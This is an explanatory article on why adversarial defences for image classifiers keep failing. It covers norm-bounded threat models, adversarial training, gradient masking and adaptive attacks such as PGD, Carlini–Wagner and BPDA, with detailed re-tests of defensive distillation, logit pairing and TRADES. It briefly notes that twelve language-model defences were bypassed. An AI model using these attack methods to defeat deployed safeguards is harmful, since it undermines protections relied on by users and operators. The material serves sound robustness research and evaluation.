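# Why new adversarial defences keep being broken: training objectives, norm limits and adaptive attacks

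## Background: attacks, defences and the limit on a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and makes a change, which may be too faint to see, so that the classifier mislabels it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Battista Biggio and colleagues, described the effect in 2013. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an extreme case in which altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to fool Inception v3, a large image network.

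A defence is any change to a model, its training or the processing of its inputs that is meant to prevent this. Few defences have lasted. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues that later attacks bypassed. Many of them had good measured results at the time. Explaining how a defence can measure well and still be broken requires a few definitions: what the attacker may do, how to measure the size of a change, what training minimises, and what one learns when an attack fails.

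### What the attacker may do

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without a threat model there is no claim that an experiment could contradict.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or has even less access. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, based on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Random values drawn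 afresh at test time can serve as the key, because the attacker knows their distribution but not the values themselves.

A robustness claim also needs a limit on what the attacker may change. Without one, the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and a classifier that answers "dog" would be correct. Most robustness claims therefore cover only small changes, and an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the stated limit. If the claim covers changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a change of ℓ2 size 3 does not contradict it.

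### Four ways to measure a change

Write the change as δ, a list with one number for each value in the image. (A colour image has three values per pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1.) A norm limit permits every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and researchers call the set of permitted changes the ε-ball. The choice of p matters a good deal. The table measures two changes in the four usual ways: a tiny one to an image of four values, and one that shifts every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255, or eight of the usual 255 steps of brightness.

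| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | All 3,072 values shifted by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary (Euclidean) length | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.031 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, and the formula above does not cover it. For ℓ∞ one takes the limit as p grows.)

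The last column uses realistic limits for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets them at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A change that just satisfies the ℓ∞ limit can be about three and a half times the ℓ2 limit. A change of 0.5 to a single value satisfies the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness inside one doesn't guarantee robustness inside the other.

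Researchers limit the norm of a perturbation because they assume, for convenience, that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance of this kind matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-limited threat model "highly limited", but argue for keeping it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands norm-limited attacks may still fail under those conditions.

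### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label; the most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the average loss by the average worst-case loss:

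min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, S the ε-ball and E the average over the data. Training alternates between the two parts. An inner attack holds the weights fixed and searches the ball around each image for the δ that raises the loss most. An ordinary training step then holds those perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. This procedure is called adversarial training, and many later defences keep its structure but change the loss, the set S or the inner attack.

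If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the model on the data in question. However, the training objective does not penalise errors outside S, so a model trained inside an ℓ∞ ball may remain weak against larger changes or changes of another shape. Also, nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses only the perturbations that the inner attack finds. If the inner attack gets worse at finding them, the measured loss falls just as it would if the model had become more robust.

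Mądry and colleagues examined the second problem. For several images, they restarted their inner attack from 100,000 random points in the ball, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than theirs. This result is decent evidence for the networks they trained, but it does not carry over to a network with a different architecture or training objective, whose loss landscape may differ.

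### Two kinds of attack

Their inner attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells, for each value, whether raising it slightly would increase the loss and by how much. One PGD step under an ℓ∞ limit is

x_new = clip( x_old + α · sign(gradient) )

where α is the step size. Take a value that starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. If its gradient is positive, the value moves to 0.51, whether the gradient was large or tiny, because only the sign counts. If the sign stays positive, it reaches 0.52 and then 0.53. The fourth step would take it to 0.54, outside the limit, and clipping returns it to 0.53. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. In practice the attack usually begins at a random point in the ball and runs for tens to thousands of steps.

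The step uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ limit lets every value move by the same amount, so the largest first-order gain comes from moving each value by the full amount in its favourable direction. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. The best direction under a given norm depends on its dual norm, which also determines how far away a linear classifier's boundary lies. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single sign step with α = ε.

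PGD takes ε as given and maximises the loss. Minimum-norm attacks turn this round and look for the smallest change that produces an error. Carlini and Wagner's version minimises

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero once the target class has the highest score and positive before that. They compute f from the logits, the raw class scores that the network's last layer turns into probabilities. The constant c sets the balance. In their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1; with c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. So they searched for the smallest c that works, with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 gradient steps in each. That is slow, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which compares attacks of this family under all four norms, notes that every round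 means running the whole attack again.

PGD either succeeds or fails on each image at one ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, from which we can calculate the result at any ε. Both attacks depend on useful gradients.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. Its true value counts an input only if the model is right for every permitted change. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this value exactly is NP-hard for norm balls, even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead report the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed.

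Suppose an attack on 1,000 images leaves 600 correctly classified. The model has been shown to fail on 400 images, but the attack's failure on the other 600 doesn't prove that the model is robust on them, so the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a second attack then fools the model on 150 of the 600, the bound drops to 45%, a possibility the first result could not rule out. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it. A lower bound requires a proof, which a certified defence supplies, but the proven bound is often well below the accuracy measured under attack.

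In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack produces. A defence can improve its measured score by lowering the worst-case loss or by raising the obscurity, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. This gap can be very large. PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before classifying it, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original style of test and less than 10% under the paper's stronger attacks. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it had 47% accuracy under the original style of test, and this barely changed under the stronger attacks.

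A single working attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. The best available evidence for an uncertified defence is that people who understood it tried hard to break it and failed.

### Gradient masking

Attacks can fail for simple reasons, such as too few steps or a badly chosen step size. They can also fail because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but following the gradients no longer leads to them.

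Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves the highest score highest, so every decision and every adversarial example stays the same. But the probability of the top class becomes almost exactly 1. If that class is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, because its terms are multiplied either by (1 − that probability) or by the small probabilities of the other classes. The computer may then round the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this problem. PGD on the cross-entropy loss had little effect on it, but dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective.

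Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and called the effect obfuscated gradients. Some of these defences contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. To attack them, the researchers ran the network unchanged but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step, which they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Other defences add randomness, which makes any single gradient mostly noise. Averaging over many random draws (Expectation over Transformation) gives a usable gradient. A third group runs a long internal computation that makes gradients vanish or explode, and attackers can bypass it with a change of variables.

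They applied these tools to the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defences were tested without any added adversarial training, and broke the seventh partially, reducing its accuracy to 55%. The other two defences, whose claims held up, were both forms of adversarial training.

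Athalye and colleagues also list signs that should make one suspect masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling in the ball turns up adversarial examples that gradients missed.
- A larger ε does not bring more successes.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack was not working properly. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. In its original evaluation, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack, which reused adversarial examples made for a different network. BPDA later reduced the defence's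 accuracy to 30%.

Attacks that use no gradients are a useful check for gradient masking. They try changes more or less at random and keep those that raise the loss. This should work less well than following gradients, so a gradient-free attack that does better suggests the gradients are masked. Croce and Hein tested a network by Xiao and colleagues with an activation function whose output jumps abruptly when its input changes slightly. Their best gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, while the gradient-free one reduced it to 20.44%. Another gradient-based attack did not reduce accuracy at all from its level on clean images. The check can miss masking, because Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models also defeat the usual gradient-free attacks.

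### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

The general remedy is to design the attack for the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defenders change the defence after seeing the attack, that attack is no longer adaptive and the evaluation has to start over. Well-known attacks run with their default settings are not adaptive, however many are used, because their makers tuned them on earlier defences.

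Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and results from different attackers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

1. A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, which starts large and halves whenever progress stalls.
2. The same procedure on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This loss divides one gap between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on it, and the trick described above no longer hides anything.
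3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, again aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a gradient-free random search with 5,000 queries per image.

The first three run for 100 steps each. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The mixture helps because attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different images, and because where one fails, another tends to work. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for nearly all the published models that Croce and Hein re-tested.

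AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, and its creators did not present it as a definitive test. The RobustBench ranking, which uses AutoAttack, excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or contain an optimisation loop, because no standard test is reliable on them. Its maintainers also invite adaptive attacks on the models it lists, partly to prevent new defences from being overfitted to AutoAttack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

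### The cycle

Most of the broken defences fail in the same way. Researchers choose a training objective that rewards good behaviour on certain perturbations: those of one norm, those that one inner attack finds, or those that an added penalty term describes. Training then improves the objective through whatever kind of solution the procedure tends to produce (its implicit bias), which may include flattening the gradient or leaving errors just outside the region the objective covers. The researchers test with attacks similar to those used in training and report high robust accuracy. Later, someone studies the defence, finds what the objective doesn't cover and writes an attack to exploit it, which lowers the robust accuracy, sometimes to zero.

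Researchers know about the problem, but it persists. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with some adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, yet they broke all thirteen defences they picked. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, his account of that work, Carlini (2020) complained that defences were failing in the same way as before. He partly blamed incentives, because a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. For language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicted in February 2025 that outsiders would be unlikely to break defences in such numbers, because attacks on large models cost too much. By October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team drawn largely from the big AI laboratories, had reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they bypassed twelve defences,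 most with success rates above 90%. *Auto-ART* (2026) still lists reliance on a single norm and gradient masking among the structural reasons why robustness claims fail.

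## Defensive distillation, logit pairing and TRADES: objectives that can hide the gradient

Defensive distillation (2015), adversarial logit pairing (2018) and TRADES (2019) train a classifier so that small changes to its input have less effect on its output. A network trained in one of these ways can score well on the usual tests either because it really is less sensitive or because its gradients no longer lead an attack to the changes that would alter its output. Later tests found that defensive distillation, the forms of logit pairing that need less computation, and the models that logit pairing's inventors released had mostly hidden the gradients. Researchers still use TRADES widely, and it usually works, but with some settings, testing with the PGD attack badly overestimates the network's robustness.

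### Defensive distillation: train hot, test cold

A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities F:

F_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

The constant T is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. If the right class has a logit of 3 and nine other classes have 0, the right class gets 69% at T = 1 but only 10.3% at T = 100.

Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one, by training the small network on the large one's output probabilities instead of the plain labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence:

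1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Step 3 minimises the cross-entropy between the two networks' outputs, −Σ_i F_i(x) log Fᵈ_i(x), averaged over the training images, where Fᵈ is the second network. This objective includes no perturbed images, so it doesn't favour a robust network over a fragile one. Papernot and colleagues point out that its ideal solution is a second network identical to the first, though they expected real training to produce a better one.

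Their argument for robustness was about derivatives. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂F_i/∂x = (1/T) · F_i · Σ_l F_l · (∂z_i/∂x − ∂z_l/∂x)

and for fixed logits a higher T makes this smaller. They argued that the weights would retain this low sensitivity when the temperature returned to 1, while admitting that the point needed more formal analysis.

Defensive distillation looked effective in tests against a targeted attack that sets the few input values with most influence on the target class to an extreme. The attack could alter at most 112 values, out of 784 in an MNIST image and 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Without distillation, it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. Distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced these rates to 0.45% and 5.11%, and changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Intermediate temperatures mostly gave intermediate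 success rates (24.67% and 67% at T = 5), so temperature appeared to control robustness.

### How the gradient became exactly zero

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. At T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother function.

Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the factor 1/T reduces the derivative only if the logits stay fixed, but they change during training. Training fits z/T to the labels, so the network learns logits roughly T times larger. They found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division by T but leaves the logits large.

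Suppose a network trained at T = 100 gives the right class a logit of 300 and each of the nine others a logit of 0. During training, the logits are divided by T, so the softmax receives 3 and 0 and gives the right class a probability of 69%. At test time it receives 300 and 0, and each wrong class gets about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. In the derivative, the term with l = i is zero, and every other term multiplies the probabilities of two different classes, at least one of which is a wrong class. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so these terms round to zero.

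| Gap between two logits | e^(−gap) | What 32-bit arithmetic stores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴, with little precision left |
| 300 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 0 |

Any gap of 104 or more gives exactly zero. Since 482 is a sum over ten logits, the gap between two of them varies from image to image, but Carlini and Wagner report that in most cases the small probabilities rounded to zero, and so did the gradient. An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in, even though adversarial examples still exist.

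### Attacking the logits instead

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first break of defensive distillation in July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. This is about 37 pixels, a third of the number the original test had allowed. In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

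Carlini and Wagner's longer study, which followed in August, took the softmax out of the attack altogether. For a target class t, the term f in their minimum-norm attack is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z are the logits. With κ = 0, f is simply the distance by which the target class trails the leader. Its derivative is +1 for the leading logit and −1 for the target's, however wide the gap, so nothing rounds to zero. Logits a hundred times larger make the gradient with respect to the image larger too, and the search for c, the weight on f, can absorb the difference in scale.

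This attack succeeded on every image tried, on both datasets and under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Because it had no limit on perturbation size, the 100% success rate means little without the distances. For a randomly chosen target class, the mean ℓ2 distance was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 against 0.33. Distillation therefore increased the distance needed, almost doubling it on CIFAR-10, but by far less than the original results implied. Under ℓ0, the attack changed only 36 pixels on average even for the hardest target class on MNIST.

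The apparent effect of temperature also disappeared. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the original attack at temperatures from 1 to 100, its success rate again fell as temperature rose. With their own attack, the correlation between temperature and mean adversarial distance was −0.05. The original curve fell because the attack became less effective at higher temperatures, while the network stayed about equally fragile.

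They also broke the defence without using its gradients. With a large κ, the attack searches for examples that a network misclassifies by a wide margin, which other networks often misclassify too. At κ = 40, examples made on an ordinary network almost always transferred to the distilled one. κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

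Several older attacks had failed on distilled networks, for different reasons. A version of the saliency attack that used logits avoided the vanishing gradient, but it gave a change in a very low logit as much weight as a change near the top, and larger logits made that error worse. The fast gradient sign method still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T, and they said they could not explain why. The failure of a few standard attacks was therefore weak evidence that the defence worked. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the defence's inventors accepted that attackers could now evade it and proposed a variant.

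### Adversarial logit pairing

Two years later the most credible defence was adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues had given it, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and added a penalty:

J(θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σ_k D( f(x_k), f(x̃_k) )

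J is the usual loss on the mixed batch, f gives the logits, x̃_k is the attacked version of image x_k, and D measures how far apart the two sets of logits are (they used an ℓ2 loss). They reasoned that a network learns from adversarial training only that a perturbed picture of a cat is still a cat, and that the pairing term also trains it to treat the perturbed picture as the same picture as the original.

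Under white-box, targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, adversarial training without the penalty kept 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding the penalty raised this to 27.9%. The best earlier defence had reached 1.5%.

Their attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten such steps cover 20/255, enough to go from the image to the edge of the ball but not from one side to the other, so an attack that starts badly has little chance to recover. The penalty also applies only at the points x̃ that the training attack finds. A network can make it small by giving similar logits throughout the ball, or by making the loss so uneven that a short attack gets stuck where the logits have barely moved. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to the measured one, and that others might develop attacks on their method.

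Two variants that need less computation should have aroused more suspicion. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both train on images with random noise added, without using an attack. Yet logit squeezing scored 86.4% on MNIST under PGD, not far below the 93.2% of adversarial training, and clean logit pairing did nearly as well. Kannan and colleagues were surprised and suggested that defences might one day require almost no extra computation.

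### The re-tests of logit pairing

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model from the public code release about four months later. They kept the original threat model of white-box, targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of up to 16/255. Raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Ordinary PGD with up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

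The inventors accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that different, unreleased models had produced the published figures. The result therefore shows that the released model is not robust and casts strong doubt on the 27.9% figure, although Engstrom and colleagues did not test the model that produced it.

Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than in an ordinary network, sometimes with a dip close to the image. Distillation masks the gradient by making it zero, whereas on this surface the gradient often points towards a small local peak, and the attack needs many more steps to get past it.

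Engstrom and colleagues also compared logit pairing's objective with the min-max problem behind adversarial training. Logit pairing adds the loss on clean images to the objective. Its training attack also pushed each image towards one chosen wrong class instead of searching for the perturbation that raised the loss most, so even a perfect attack of this kind would not have trained the network on the strongest perturbations.

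Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then tested the whole family on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks were again white-box and under an ℓ∞ limit, which was 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other two datasets. Only the Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted. They first searched for the best step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack from many random points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. On MNIST the strongest attack used 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, or two million gradient steps per image, compared with 40 in the default test.

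The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, first under the default PGD attack and then under the strongest one. "Half" and "full" refer to the share of attacked images in each training batch.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 → 4.1 | 2.8 → 0.0 | 12.2 → 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 → 5.0 | 27.0 → 1.7 | 12.8 → 0.8 |
| Clean images plus adversarial pairing | 96.0 → 88.9 | 23.6 → 10.7 | 17.2 → 0.8 |
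| Half adversarial training | 95.6 → 88.2 | 18.6 → 7.3 | 25.1 → 9.4 |
| Half adversarial training plus pairing | 97.2 → 89.9 | 21.8 → 10.5 | 26.3 → 13.5 |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2 → 88.0 | 16.0 → 6.7 | 25.5 → 16.3 |
| Full adversarial training plus pairing | 96.6 → 85.7 | 19.0 → 6.4 | 25.4 → 16.5 |

The two cheap methods collapse everywhere. So does the Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, which fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

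Adversarial pairing does better. Added to half adversarial training, it raises accuracy under the strongest attack by between 1.7 and 4.1 points. Added to full adversarial training, it has no clear benefit. Accuracy falls slightly in two cases and rises in the third by 0.2 points, which is two images out of a thousand. On Tiny ImageNet, full adversarial training without any pairing beats half adversarial training with it. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the gains were real, since a more distorted loss surface could also have produced them. Training on clean images plus pairing matches adversarial training on MNIST but gives almost no robustness on Tiny ImageNet, which shows the risk of testing on only one dataset.

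A check without true gradients would not have exposed the problem on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the effect of small random changes. It left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy, whereas a single PGD run with larger steps left 39.0%. A loss surface full of small peaks obstructs both kinds of search, and taking larger steps from more starting points helped.

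### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also compares a network's output on a clean image with its output on a perturbed one. Its training objective is

min over θ of E[ CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are equal. The weight β sets how much performance on clean images is traded for stability. Unlike in logit pairing, the inner attack searches for the change to the image that maximises the quantity the penalty reduces, so the term describes a worst case. But the objective uses the label only for the clean image, so the inner attack looks for a change in the output regardless of the right answer.

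Many later defences build on TRADES or compare themselves with it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, noticed its resemblance to logit pairing and checked whether it had the same fault. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings, differing only in the random seed, gave these accuracies in per cent:

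| Run | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable run scores better on the first two measures but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack. It was the weakest of the four attacks on the regular run and by far the strongest on the unstable one, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

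The usual way of choosing a model also tends to favour checkpoints that mask their gradients. Li and colleagues followed common practice and kept the checkpoint that scored highest under ten-step PGD. Masking raises that score. A researcher who trained with several seeds and published the best model would run the same risk.

### When TRADES fails

To see how common the problem was, Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. These are the numbers of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100:

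| β | Batch 128, learning rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every run failed at β = 1, but only 2 of 50 failed at β = 6. Between those values, small batches and high learning rates made failure more likely.

Stability also depends on the dataset. With batches of 256, one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable at β = 1 and none were at higher values, while all three runs on Tiny ImageNet at β = 3 were unstable. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual for such networks. When Li and colleagues lowered it twice during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 3 were stable, but the three at β = 1 were still unstable, with average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

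So TRADES looks fairly safe with a high β and a falling learning rate, but not with a low β on a dataset with many classes. All the runs used one architecture, and some settings had only three runs, so the exact boundary may well be different for other networks. TRADES results that rest on a short PGD test are doubtful, while those measured with AutoAttack already include the drop and need no correction for it.

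### The explanation and the repair

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the KL term, which the inner attack increases by pushing the clean and perturbed outputs apart and training reduces by pulling them together. They suggest that the network can keep this term low by settling where gradient-based attacks no longer change the output much.

Several measurements fit this explanation. When a run became unstable, the gap between training accuracy on clean and attacked images suddenly shrank, and in some epochs (passes through the training data) the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The gradients of the KL term with respect to the weights spiked in the same batches as the gradients of the whole loss, while those of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

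The best evidence comes from changing the inner attack. Li and colleagues kept the KL penalty but generated the perturbed images with ordinary PGD, which uses the right label. The masking almost disappeared, with accuracy at 24.2% under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%, so they did not recommend this as a remedy. The result also complicates the comparison with logit pairing, whose training attacks used class labels but whose released models were still masked. Penalising differences between outputs does not seem to be enough on its own to cause masking.

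For early detection they used a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x_k, then under an ℓ∞ limit

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x_k − x, g⟩

The first term is the most that the loss could gain anywhere in the ball if it were linear with slope g. (It contains the ℓ1 norm because that is the dual of ℓ∞.) The second term is the part of that gain the attack has already achieved. For an image of two values with ε = 0.03 and g = (2, −1), the largest possible gain is 0.09. A change of (0.03, −0.03) achieves all of it, so FOSC is 0. A change of (0.03, 0.03) gains only 0.03, so FOSC is 0.06. In a stable training run, FOSC is near zero at the end of the attack. In an unstable run, it jumps within one epoch, even though accuracy under PGD hardly changes. FOSC would not have detected the problem with defensive distillation, because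 it is also zero when the gradient is exactly zero.

Some unstable runs recovered without help. In one, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142 and FOSC dropped almost to zero in the same epoch. Li and colleagues think a difficult batch caused a step large enough to move the network out of the uneven region, and they try to cause such a step deliberately. They compute FOSC after each epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, about a twentieth of the epoch at a batch size of 256. They also do not select any version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

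On the seeds that had failed, the repair raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, nearly matching the 20.1% of regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing method that flattens the loss by training against small changes to the weights, did not help. At β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with it, compared with seven of ten without it.

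## How the choice of optimiser and norm decides which attack works

Defensive distillation and logit pairing mostly hid the gradients that attacks follow, but a classifier with usable gradients can still have a weakness that its training loss doesn't reveal. A large model can usually fit its training data in many ways with about equally low loss, and these solutions resist different shapes of input change. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the architecture both influence which solution training reaches. The training procedure's tendency to reach certain solutions is called its implicit bias. For linear classifiers, we can calculate this bias exactly, along with the attack it leaves them open to.

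### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and answers according to the score's sign. Its boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. Adding a change δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can do:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

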